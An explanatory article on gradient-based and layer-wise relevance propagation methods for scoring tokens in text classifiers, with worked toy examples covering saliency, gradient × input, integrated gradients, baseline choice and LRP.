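# Gradient and relevance-propagation attribution for text models, and how signed scores cancel

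## Why are tokens scored through their embeddings and not their index numbers?

Attribution methods score how much each part of a model's input contributed to one particular output. For a text model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the scores usually appear as shading on the words of the passage. Developers use the shading mostly for debugging. A classifier may do well on its test set because it learned what its developers intended or because it learned an accidental pattern in the data, and the scores are one way to find out which.

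Two families of methods compute these scores by working backward through the network. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to very small changes in the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each layer, layer by layer, back to the input. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to text, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, after others had used it on images. Because of the way text enters a model, both families first give each token a list of positive and negative numbers, hundreds in most models, and whoever uses the method has to decide how to turn that list into one score.

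### From a sentence to a logit

Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a page from the software company's course on language models, traces the sentence "I hate this so much!" through a small sentiment classifier. The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a compact transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models), fine-tuned to sort sentences into positive and negative. A program called the tokenizer splits the sentence into six tokens, including the exclamation mark, and adds a marker token at each end. It then replaces each of the eight tokens with its index, which is its row number in the model's vocabulary list. The indices are 101, 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999 and 102, where 5223 is the index for "hate".

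The model's first layer uses each index number to look up a row in a table that has one row per token. Row 5223 is the embedding of "hate", a vector of 768 numbers, learned in training, that represents the word inside the model. The later layers don't use the index numbers. They operate on the eight vectors, mixing information between them, and a final component, the head, turns the result into two logits, the raw scores for the two classes. For this sentence, the logits are 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, here 99.95% for negative.

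Attribution here means working out how much of a single output number, the 4.17, is due to "hate". A model with several outputs has a different set of attributions for each, so Captum's *FAQ*, part of the documentation for Meta's open-source attribution library, has users choose one output first. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* gives an intuitive meaning for the sign: removing a token with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the chosen class, and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

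Gradient methods answer the question with slopes. Take the function that squares a number. At 3 its value is 9 and its slope is 6, which means that for a small step away from 3 the value changes by about six times the step. A step of 0.1 should give 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. A step of 2 should give 21, and the true value is 25. A function of many inputs has one slope for each of them, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. For a neural network, one backward pass computes the whole list. Written out, with g for the gradient at the input x and h for a small change in x,

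f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + h · g

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes this as replacing the model with its tangent plane at the input. No flat surface fits the model better very close to that point. Further away, nothing guarantees the fit at all, as the step of 2 already showed for a function far simpler than a network.

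### How to tell whether a score is right

Scores can look sensible and still misrepresent the model. What matters in debugging is faithfulness, the extent to which the scores reflect what the model used. Researchers can't measure this directly in a large network, so they rely on indirect tests.

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, removes or masks one token, runs the model again, and records how much the output changes. Because it measures the model's behaviour directly, it is a natural benchmark for methods that need less computation, but it has weaknesses. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting either word may change almost nothing, because the other still expresses the negative judgement. The model may also handle the shortened sentence oddly for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

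A second kind of test deletes many tokens in order of their scores. Arras and colleagues did this with a network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics, using 4,963 test documents of at least 100 tokens. For posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first and measured the fall in accuracy. A steeper fall meant that the scores had identified the evidence better. For misclassified posts, they first deleted the words with the lowest scores for the true topic. If negative scores mark words that count against a topic, accuracy should rise, and with LRP scores it did. As a substitute for removing each word, they set its vector to zero and kept its position in the text.

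Neither test comes with a known answer for which tokens the model uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) built datasets that do. They took ordinary datasets of film reviews and online comments and made each 20% larger by adding real texts with made-up tokens inserted. In the added texts, the inserted tokens alone determined the label. In the easiest version, one token meant class 0 and another class 1. In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. To check that the models had learned the rule, the researchers tested them on texts where only the inserted tokens indicated the label. Models trained on the mixture got at least 99.7% right, while counterparts trained on the original data got 50%, the rate expected by chance. The researchers therefore knew which tokens the model was using, and could count how many of them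 a method put at the top of its ranking (precision at k, where k is the number of inserted tokens) and measure how far down the ranking one had to go to find them all.

This test provides certainty, but its evidence is artificial. An invented token that determines the label by itself is a cruder cue than most of what a model learns from language, so a method that passes may still fail on subtler cues. Failure is harder to excuse because the cue is so simple.

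### The index is a label

Gradient methods were familiar from image models, where the input consists of pixel brightnesses. A pixel value of 121 is slightly brighter than 120, and replacing one with the other still leaves a picture. The slope of the output with respect to that value therefore describes how the output changes if the pixel gets a little brighter. The direct equivalent for text would be the slope of the negative logit with respect to a token's index number, such as the 5223 in the third position.

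Captum's documentation warns that when a model takes token indices as input, gradients cannot be computed with respect to those indices. Its tutorial *Multimodal VQA Interpret* explains that this is because the indices are integers. Another tutorial, *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, adds that some methods need to scale or subtract their inputs, which also cannot be done with indices. These explanations are correct, but they can make the problem look merely technical, as if a program might avoid it by storing the index as a decimal and interpolating smoothly between rows of the embedding table.

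A smooth curve would not help, because the model does not use the order of the rows. In the sentiment classifier's vocabulary, going by Hugging Face's example sentences, "this" is number 2023 and "my" is 2026, while "life" is 2166 and "much" is 2172. Other vocabularies are no different. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo and colleagues, 2025) prints part of the list for Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. "Talking" and the German word "zurück" come just before "Connection", which has index 9965, and "Active" and the fragment "bbe" come just after it. Across the whole vocabulary, the embeddings of neighbouring tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.024, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

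Now renumber the vocabulary. Give "hate" the index 12 and "wonderful" the index 5223, shuffle all the other tokens as well, and move the rows of the embedding table to match. The tokenizer now turns "I hate this so much!" into an entirely different string of integers. The lookup nevertheless fetches exactly the same eight vectors as before, every later layer does exactly the same arithmetic, and the logits come out at 4.17 and −3.35 again. For a model that predicts the next token one must also reorder the output side, which has an entry for each token, and then its predictions carry over unchanged too. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, states this as a lemma. The proof takes a few lines, because the layers between the two tables never handle the indices at all. (The lemma serves a larger argument about text in reverse order, but it holds without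 that argument.)

Suppose someone drew a smooth curve through the logits for tokens 5222, 5223 and 5224 and measured its slope at "hate". Renumbering the tokens would give "hate" different neighbours, so the slope would change and might switch sign. Since renumbering changes nothing that affects the model's output, the slope can't measure how the model uses the word.

Token indices are hardly random, since many vocabularies list tokens roughly by frequency, and a vocabulary can also be sorted by meaning. Rho and colleagues sorted one this way because they were running language models on encrypted text, where small errors cause neighbouring rows to blend, and they wanted neighbours to be alike. After the reordering, "connection" sat at 18931 among "Connection", "connect" and "extension", and the average similarity of neighbours rose to 0.271. A slope along this list would be less absurd, but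 it would still depend on an ordering that somebody chose outside the model. A single line also gives each token only two neighbours, whereas "hate" can differ from other words in many ways at once, which embeddings can represent.

### Replacing one token with another

There is a way to bring the choice of token within reach of calculus without pretending that the vocabulary has an order. Write the token as a one-hot vector x, with as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, all of them 0 except for a single 1 at position i. Let E be the embedding table. Then

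x E = row i of E = e_i

since the multiplication wipes out every row but one. Lookup and multiplication give the same embedding. The difference, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out, is that the lookup has no derivative and the multiplication does. A one-hot vector also treats all tokens alike, each being as far from any other as the next. Renumbering the vocabulary shuffles the entries, and the slope that belongs to "wonderful" simply moves along with "wonderful".

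Let f be the logit to explain and g its gradient with respect to the embedding at one position in the text. By the chain rule, the slope of f along entry v of the one-hot vector is e_v · g. To replace token i with token v, one lowers entry i from 1 to 0 and raises entry v from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the logit is therefore

e_v · g − e_i · g = (e_v − e_i) · g

To estimate how replacing a word changes the logit, we subtract the old embedding from the new one, multiply each component of the difference by the matching component of the gradient, and add the products. For example, with three dimensions instead of 768, suppose "hate" has the embedding (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), "like" has (−0.1, 0.3, 0.5), and the gradient of the negative logit at this position is (2, 1, −1). The difference between "like" and "hate" is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Multiplying by the gradient gives −1.0, +0.5 and −0.4, which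 add up to −0.9. The estimated negative logit for "I like this so much!" is therefore 0.9 lower than for the original sentence.

The method comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to find the smallest edit that would fool a text classifier. It computed the score for the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, and picked the replacement with the largest estimated increase. Its main targets were models that read text letter by letter. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from World, at 57%, to Science and Technology, at 95%. For a six-token sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000, testing every single-token replacement exactly takes about 180,000 runs of the model, while the estimate takes one forward and one backward pass for all of them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, uses HotFlip to show how closely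 such attacks are related to attribution.

A similar approximation lets leave-one-out run with less computation. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to reward models, which grade the text that other models produce. Replacing each of N tokens in turn with an empty one takes N runs of the reward model. The approximation scores token i as (e_i − e_∅) · g, where e_∅ is the embedding of the empty token, and gets all N scores from a single backward pass. The subtraction is in the opposite order from HotFlip's because this score measures the effect of having the token, not of replacing it.

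These estimates come from the tangent plane, so they are most reliable for very small steps, and replacing a word is never a very small step. Even the tokens nearest to "hate" are some distance away, most are far off, and the network can curve in between in ways that the slope at "hate" doesn't capture. HotFlip's version for whole words largely avoided this problem because of restrictions meant to preserve the meaning of the sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if it had the same part of speech as the original word and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, which kept the steps short. These restrictions also left few usable replacements, and the attack produced only 41 successful examples, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly.

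Cardoso and colleagues tested the gradient estimate without such a constraint. They wanted to find prompts that strongly activate a given internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each of 50 features, they took prompts from different stages of a search and tried 128 single-token replacements. Half came from the 1,024 tokens that the estimate ranked best, and half came from the model's own predictions of a likely token, which don't use the gradient. Among the top-ranked tokens, the helpful replacements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a higher rank hardly made an improvement more likely, though the largest improvements did cluster near the top. The model's predictions included many helpful replacements that the estimate had ranked poorly. The worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

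The estimate is still informative, because when the same researchers drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, the better-ranked ranges contained more improvements. An attacker can use it as a coarse filter and then check the promising candidates by running the model. The noise is a bigger problem for someone who wants to explain a single prediction and reads the estimate for one word as the effect of changing that word. Distance is the obvious explanation for the errors, but Cardoso and colleagues sorted replacements by rank rather than distance, so their result doesn't show that distance is the cause.

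### Three colour channels and 768 dimensions

The gradient with respect to a token's embedding exists, and it depends on the model rather than on how the vocabulary is numbered. So attribution seems to work for text as it does for images. Arras and colleagues make the same comparison, writing that one can pool the scores for all the dimensions of a word's vector much as one pools the scores for the red, green and blue components of a pixel.

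The parallel between pixel channels and embedding dimensions holds for the arithmetic but is weaker for the meaning. Each of a pixel's three channels has a name and a physical sense. If the red channel counts for a class and the blue channel counts against it, a person can understand that making the spot redder and less blue would raise the model's score for that class. The network of Arras and colleagues had 300 numbers per word, the sentiment classifier has 768, and Mistral 7B, an open language model of moderate size, has 4,096. None of these dimensions has a name. Training determines what they encode, usually spreading many properties over many dimensions, and the result differs from one training run to another. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) compared Mistral 7B with Llemma 7B, which has exactly the same set of tokens, and found that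 the two sets of embeddings differ markedly in structure. A finding such as "dimension 412 of 'hate' scored +0.03" is therefore not useful, because only the word as a whole has a meaning that a reader can check.

Pixels have another advantage. Nearly every small change to a pixel gives another possible pixel, but the embeddings of a vocabulary are a finite set of points in an enormous space, with no tokens between them. The points don't lie on a smooth surface connecting the words either. Robinson and colleagues tested that idea on four open models and rejected it for all four. The gradient can still be computed, because the network is defined for any vector of the right length, whether or not it corresponds to a word. But a gradient at "hate" describes how the output would change if the model received a vector very slightly different from the one for "hate", and no text would produce that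 input.

Some attribution methods also run the model on vectors that are not the embedding of any word, such as points on the straight line between a word's embedding and a neutral reference vector. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) argues that gradients at these points may be misleading because the model has never learned to handle such inputs. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also notes that the points may lie far from any real word.

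A point that matches no token may still be meaningful to the model. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) fed Llama 3 and other models points on the line between "apples" and "bananas", none of which matched any token. Along the line, Llama 3's answer to whether the thing was red moved smoothly from yes to no, while its answer to whether it was a fruit stayed yes. When asked for the thing's most common colour, Llama 3 and some of the other models answered green somewhere in the middle, though they gave that answer for neither apples nor bananas. So a model may treat a point between two words as something with a coherent meaning of its own. But "apples" and "bananas" are plural nouns for similar objects and fit the same sentences. The experiment offers little evidence about the line from "hate" to a neutral reference vector, which doesn't represent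 a word.

The most common neutral reference is the zero vector, according to the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial. In an image, zero in all three channels is black, a colour that the model has often seen, though black can itself be evidence, as in a photograph of a night sky. In text, a zero vector is different from a missing word. Removing a word shortens the sentence and moves the later words up, whereas a zero vector keeps the sentence the same length and fills the position with something that matches no entry in the vocabulary. Most transformers then add or mix in information about the position, so the deeper layers no longer receive zero. The index 0 does not stand for absence either. In Hugging Face's example it belongs to a padding token, which fills up the shorter of two sentences when the model processes both together, and the software has to supply an attention mask, a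 separate list of ones and zeros, to make the model disregard it.

Scores on embeddings measure something about the model, within the limits of a local slope or a chosen reference, but they give one number per dimension when the reader wants one per token. For the eight tokens of "I hate this so much!", the gradient of the negative logit has 8 times 768 numbers, or 6,144. Captum recommends summing the dimensions of each token. The researchers whom Bastings and colleagues survey have also averaged the dimensions, averaged their absolute values, taken the length of the gradient vector, and multiplied the gradient by the embedding before summing, which lets positive and negative parts offset each other within one word. The choice of method can change which tokens rank highest. In a film review that Bastings and colleagues ran through a sentiment classifier, the token "eastwood" received the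 highest score when they took the length of its gradient, and the lowest when they multiplied the same gradient by the embedding and summed.

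## How do gradient methods score a token?

The token "eastwood" can rank first or last because the two calculations measure different things. The length of the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's vector. The product of gradient and embedding estimates how much of the output is due to the vector's presence. Integrated gradients also measures contribution, but it uses gradients from many points instead of one.

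We can compare gradient methods on a toy classifier. It takes the two-word review "dreadful film" as input, looks up three numbers for each word, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, and adds the products to get the logit for "negative". Because the model is linear, the gradient of the logit with respect to these numbers equals the weights for any input.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Products |
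|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | (0.5, −1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 |
| film | (1, 0.5, 1) | (2, −3, −1) | 2, −1.5, −1 |

The products for "dreadful" add up to 3 and those for "film" to −0.5, so the logit is 2.5.

### Saliency

Saliency, the size of the gradient, came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear image classifier, where a pixel with a large weight has a large influence on the class score. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so they approximated it with a linear function around a given image and used that function's weights, which are the gradient of the class score. They took the gradient's absolute values and kept the largest among each pixel's three colour channels. They interpreted the resulting map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. With an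 image-segmentation step added, the maps located objects in a 2013 competition with an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had not been trained on object locations.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the same calculation to word embeddings. They displayed each word as a row of 60 cells, one for the absolute gradient in each dimension. To get a single score per word, one can add up the absolute values (the L1 norm) or take the length of the gradient vector (the L2 norm):

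L1 = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

L2 = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

The L2 norm of the gradient is the rate at which the output rises when the embedding moves in the direction of steepest increase. The L1 norm is the highest rate possible when every dimension can move up or down independently by the same amount.

In the toy model, the gradient for "dreadful" has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2.45, while the gradient for "film" has norms of 6 and 3.74. Saliency therefore ranks "film" first, although "film" slightly lowers the negative logit and "dreadful" supplies all the evidence for it. The ranking is correct for sensitivity, because a small change to the vector for "film" in the right direction would move the logit further than an equally small change to the vector for "dreadful". But sensitivity differs from contribution. Even in a linear model, an input's contribution is its weight times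 its value, so the weight alone measures importance only if the values are all of similar size. Saliency is also never negative, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a real model. They gave a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The saliency scores credited the second clause and not the first. Yet the network classified the full sentence as very negative and the second clause on its own as confidently positive, so the first clause must have decided the outcome. They concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases. A year later, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) called the assumption that the score is a linear combination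 of the inputs "overly strong".

### Gradient × input

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, arrived at the second method through the one-hot vector. They took the slope along the entry for the word that is actually in the text:

score = e · g

where e is the word's embedding and g the gradient at its position. The tangent plane shows what the number means. Put h = −e into the approximation f(e + h) ≈ f(e) + h · g, keeping all other words fixed, and it becomes

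f(e) − f(0) ≈ e · g

Gradient × input estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to the zero vector. It is equivalent to HotFlip with the zero vector as the replacement word and the sign reversed. Like other first-order estimates, it is most reliable for small changes, but the step to zero is as long as the embedding itself.

In a linear model the estimate is exact. The scores are 3 for "dreadful" and −0.5 for "film". Zeroing the vector for "dreadful" lowers the logit from 2.5 to −0.5, and zeroing the vector for "film" instead raises it to 3. The scores are signed, and in a linear model they add up to the output, apart from any constant term.

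Denil and colleagues discarded the sign because they wanted the words and sentences whose change would affect the model most. They used the scores to pick sentences out of film reviews, then ran a separate, simpler classifier on the extracts. With at most a fifth of the sentences, it was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% on the full reviews and 73.2% on randomly chosen sentences. The method evidently found sentences that express an opinion. Because the extracts were tested on a different classifier, the experiment is weaker evidence about whether the original network relied on those sentences.

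### Saturation and integrated gradients

Adding a cap to the toy model limits the contribution of "dreadful" to 2, although its products still add up to 3. The logit is now 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Networks can build such a cap from ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, because 2 − ReLU(2 − p) equals p when p is at most 2 and equals 2 when p is larger.

Small changes to "dreadful" don't change the logit, because the word's evidence is well above the cap. Its gradient is (0, 0, 0), so saliency and gradient × input both give it a score of 0. Yet the word decides the classification, since zeroing its vector drops the logit from 1.5 to −0.5. This problem is called saturation. The output has levelled off, and a gradient taken there doesn't reflect how much the word raised the output before its evidence reached the cap.

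Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a one-variable version of this example to argue for integrated gradients. The user chooses a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input. With x for the embeddings of the whole text and b for the baseline, the points on the line are

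x(α) = b + α(x − b), with α running from 0 to 1

At each point one computes the gradient. The score of token i is the average of its gradients along the line, multiplied by its displacement from the baseline:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · average of g_i(x(α))

With zero vectors as the baseline for the capped model, the products for "dreadful" add up to 3α at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. They reach the cap of 2 when α is two thirds. The gradient is (2, −1, 1) up to that point and zero afterwards, so its average over the path is (1.33, −0.67, 0.67). The dot product of this average with the embedding is 2, which is the amount the word adds to the logit.

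| | "dreadful", no cap | "film", no cap | "dreadful", cap | "film", cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (L2) | 2.45 | 3.74 | 0 | 3.74 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Drop in logit when the vector becomes zero | 3 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The scores in the third row add up to the difference between the logit and its value at the baseline, which is zero here. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

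sum of all IG_i = f(x) − f(b)

Integrated gradients divides the difference in output between the input and the baseline among the tokens. The scores add up to this difference because each small step along the line between the baseline and the input changes the output by the gradient times the step, and these changes sum to the total change. If the two outputs differ, at least one token must therefore get a nonzero score. Scores can be positive or negative.

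The method also gives credit to both words when a review calls a film "dreadful" and "awful". Suppose each word contributes 3 and the logit is their sum, capped at 2. Deleting either word leaves the logit at 2, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. When the method scales the word vectors up from zero, both words contribute until the sum reaches the cap, one third of the way along, so each gets a score of 1.

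Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so methods that satisfy it can divide that total differently. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs from baseline to actual value, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They argue that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer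 four other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients.

In practice, a program averages the gradient over m evenly spaced points. For "dreadful" in the capped model, ten points give 1.8 and a hundred give 1.98. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) notes that a single point with a zero baseline gives plain gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to bring the sum within 5% of its proper value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both text and pictures, used only eight. To report what share of the attribution fell on text and what share on the image, it summed each token's signed scores across dimensions, then took the absolute value of the total.

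Using more interpolation points makes the integral more accurate but hardly changes which words score highest. The choice of baseline matters much more. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) increased the number of points from 50 to 250 for BERT, which cut the completeness error from 0.304 to 0.055 but only marginally improved the word ranking on deletion tests.

### Choosing a baseline for text

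*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) presents a case where integrated gradients appears to fail like the plain gradient. A ReLU neuron is off at the baseline, at the input and everywhere between, so every gradient on the path is zero and so is every score. Completeness requires the scores to sum to zero here, because the output is the same at both ends. A baseline where the neuron is on would have given nonzero scores. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the general point that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its reference, and that anyone who publishes one should state the reference.

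Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no information and for which the model's output is near zero. For text, they chose the zero vector. They concede that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero can represent a word with no importance. However, when integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering model, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) attributed this to the zero baseline.

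Other users fill the text with padding tokens, the average of all embeddings, or the mask token, which BERT and its relatives learn to treat as a gap. Marker tokens at the ends of the text usually stay as they are, so their displacement, and therefore their score, is zero. Enguehard prefers the mask to padding because the padding embedding is untrained and might lie close to some particular word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* also prefers the mask, but suggests the opposite reason, that training may have altered the padding embedding. More helpfully, it reports that with 50 tokens, the model's output was 0.08 on an all-mask text and 0.69 on an all-padding one.

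The experiments don't agree on which method is best. In the tests with planted tokens by Bastings and colleagues, integrated gradients on BERT with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine combinations of dataset and rule, so integrating along a path didn't help. A mask baseline gave higher precision in seven of the nine and the same in the other two. For a single planted token in short reviews, it raised precision from 0.29 to 0.71. (These figures are for logits. Explaining probabilities instead lowered the 0.71 to 0.48.) A padding baseline was erratic, with a precision of 0.79 for a single token and 0.14 for ordered pairs in the same reviews.

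Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found the reverse. Their model, based on the BERT variant RoBERTa, rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. They tried zero, mask, padding and average baselines on four collections of texts. The differences were small, but the mask baseline consistently did worst in tests that removed the top-scoring words or kept only those words. They chose zero, partly because the model's output on zero vectors was closest to zero for most text lengths. A baseline that works for one classifier evidently may not work for another, even a closely related one, and it is worth checking the model's output at the baseline each time.

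Most chatbots run on models that predict the next token and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, so the mask comes to mean "no information here". But its training replaces whole tokens, so it covers the two ends of the path and not the blends between them. The paper argues that next-token models never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) likewise reports that a path from zero performs poorly on large language models because the inputs along it are far from any in their training. However, *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients more reliable on such models than two simpler gradient methods.

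### Paths that stay closer to words

Whatever the baseline, the straight line passes through vectors that match no word. With a zero baseline, for example, every word's vector is at half its length at the halfway point. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* therefore uses a path that stays closer to real words. The algorithm starts at the word to be scored and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. Each dimension must move steadily from its value in the word to its value in the baseline, so the algorithm adjusts any dimensions of a neighbour that break this rule. In one of the method's two versions, it then picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the chosen neighbour. Because of the adjustments, the points are still not words, but for DistilBERT on short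 film reviews their average distance from the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227.

With padding as the baseline, this method beat the straight line in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The main measure was the log-odds score, which is the average change in the log probability of the predicted class after masking the top-scoring fifth of the words. More negative scores are better. On long film reviews, DistilBERT's score went from −0.446 to −0.878, but choosing the words along the path at random from the whole vocabulary still gave −0.834. Having the path pass near words may have helped, but whether those words were related to the word being scored made little difference.

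Enguehard's results cast doubt on the rest of the explanation. With padding as the baseline, the bent path again did better in eight of nine comparisons, but with the mask as the baseline, the straight path had the better log-odds score in all nine. For DistilBERT on the short reviews, bending the path improved the score from −0.954 to −1.222, while keeping it straight and switching the baseline to the mask improved the score to −1.96.

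The bent path also makes completeness harder to achieve in practice. Adding points lengthens the path and increases the error, whereas on a straight line it makes the sum more accurate. One can instead insert midpoints between existing points, and the original paper reported errors below 5% for DistilBERT on the short reviews. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* measured a median error of 33% for the same method, model and dataset, and 110% for BERT on long reviews. Its version spaces points evenly along the straight line and picks a word near each, which reduced the median error to between 15% and 31%. It also scored better on most deletion tests, but it switched the baseline from padding to the mask at the same time. Its log-odds score for DistilBERT on the short reviews was −1.65, worse than Enguehard's score from a straight line with a mask baseline, though its score for BERT was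 slightly better.

Even if every point on the path were a real word, the words together might not make a sentence. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) raises the same objection for genetic data, where each value on such a path may be valid but nobody has observed the combination. Enguehard instead moves one word at a time from the mask token to its own embedding and keeps the other words fixed. This beat ordinary integrated gradients in most of the tests, and its results depended much less on whether the baseline was the mask or padding. However, every word needs its own path, and running the method for BERT on 2,000 long reviews took about five days on a single graphics processor. Aghababaei and colleagues, using a zero baseline, found it ten times slower than ordinary integrated gradients. It did better only on texts of up to about ten tokens,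 and then on only one of two measures.

Completeness now holds for each word separately. The dimension scores of word i add up to

f(x) − f(x with word i masked)

before a final rescaling. This is leave-one-out, so anyone who wants only one number per word can get it exactly without computing a gradient. The method should therefore do well on tests that mask words and watch the output, and it has the weakness of leave-one-out as well: in the capped example with "dreadful" and "awful", both words score zero again.

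## How does layer-wise relevance propagation score a token?

LRP divides the logit among the input tokens, whereas the gradient methods measure a response to a change in the input, whether a tiny step or the full distance from a baseline. Working backward from the logit, LRP assigns each neuron a share, called its relevance, and divides that share among the neurons that feed it, until it reaches the dimensions of every embedding. A token's score is the signed sum of the relevance of its embedding dimensions.

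Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They defined it by a constraint, called conservation, and left the formula open. Each neuron must pass on all the relevance it receives, so that the relevance in each layer adds up to the output. Conservation resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, where the scores add up to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline.

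Conservation alone allows some poor divisions. In an example from Bach and colleagues, a linear classifier's output is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. In the linear "dreadful film" classifier, the products were 1, 1 and 1 for "dreadful" and 2, −1.5 and −1 for "film". Their absolute values add up to 3 and 4.5, so "dreadful" would get 1 of the 2.5 logit and "film" would get 1.5. These scores add up to the logit, but "film" ranks first and appears to support a class that it slightly opposes.

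### The basic rule

A typical neuron k multiplies the activation a_i of each neuron below it by a weight w_ik, adds up these contributions and a constant b_k, called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU:

z_k = Σ_i a_i w_ik + b_k

a_k = ReLU(z_k)

The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance R_k in proportion to the contributions. Neuron i collects its shares from all the neurons that it feeds:

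R_i = Σ_k (a_i w_ik / z_k) · R_k

An input that pushed against the neuron's total gets a share with the opposite sign to R_k.

In this example of the rule, the "dreadful film" classifier now has a hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, A and B, with no biases. Its logit is A minus B. The embeddings are the same as before, and the table lists what each embedding dimension contributes.

| | From "dreadful" | From "film" | Total |
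|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2, 1, 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 3 |
| Neuron B | 1, 0, 0 | −1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The logit is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Neuron A contributed 3 to it and neuron B contributed −0.5, so these are the relevances they pass back to their inputs. The inputs to A add up to 3, the same as its relevance, so each dimension gets what it contributed. The inputs to B add up to 0.5, but its relevance is −0.5, so each dimension gets its contribution with the sign reversed. Adding the shares from A and B gives 1, 1 and 1 for the dimensions of "dreadful", and 2, −1.5 and −1 for those of "film". Summing over each token's dimensions gives a score of 3 for "dreadful" and −0.5 for "film".

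Gradient × input gives the same scores, dimension by dimension, and it does so in every ReLU network without biases. Let g_k be the slope of the logit with respect to the activation a_k. At the output, the relevance is the logit times a slope of 1. Now suppose that R_k = a_k g_k for every neuron in some layer. If a ReLU neuron is on, a_k equals z_k, and the denominator of the basic rule cancels:

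R_i = Σ_k (a_i w_ik / z_k) · a_k g_k = a_i Σ_k w_ik g_k = a_i g_i

If a neuron is off, its activation and slope are both zero, so it drops out of the sum. The chain rule then carries the relation from each layer to the one below, down to the embeddings, where relevance is the embedding times the gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) worked this out in *Not Just A Black Box*. The same cancellation occurs with biases as long as z_k includes them.

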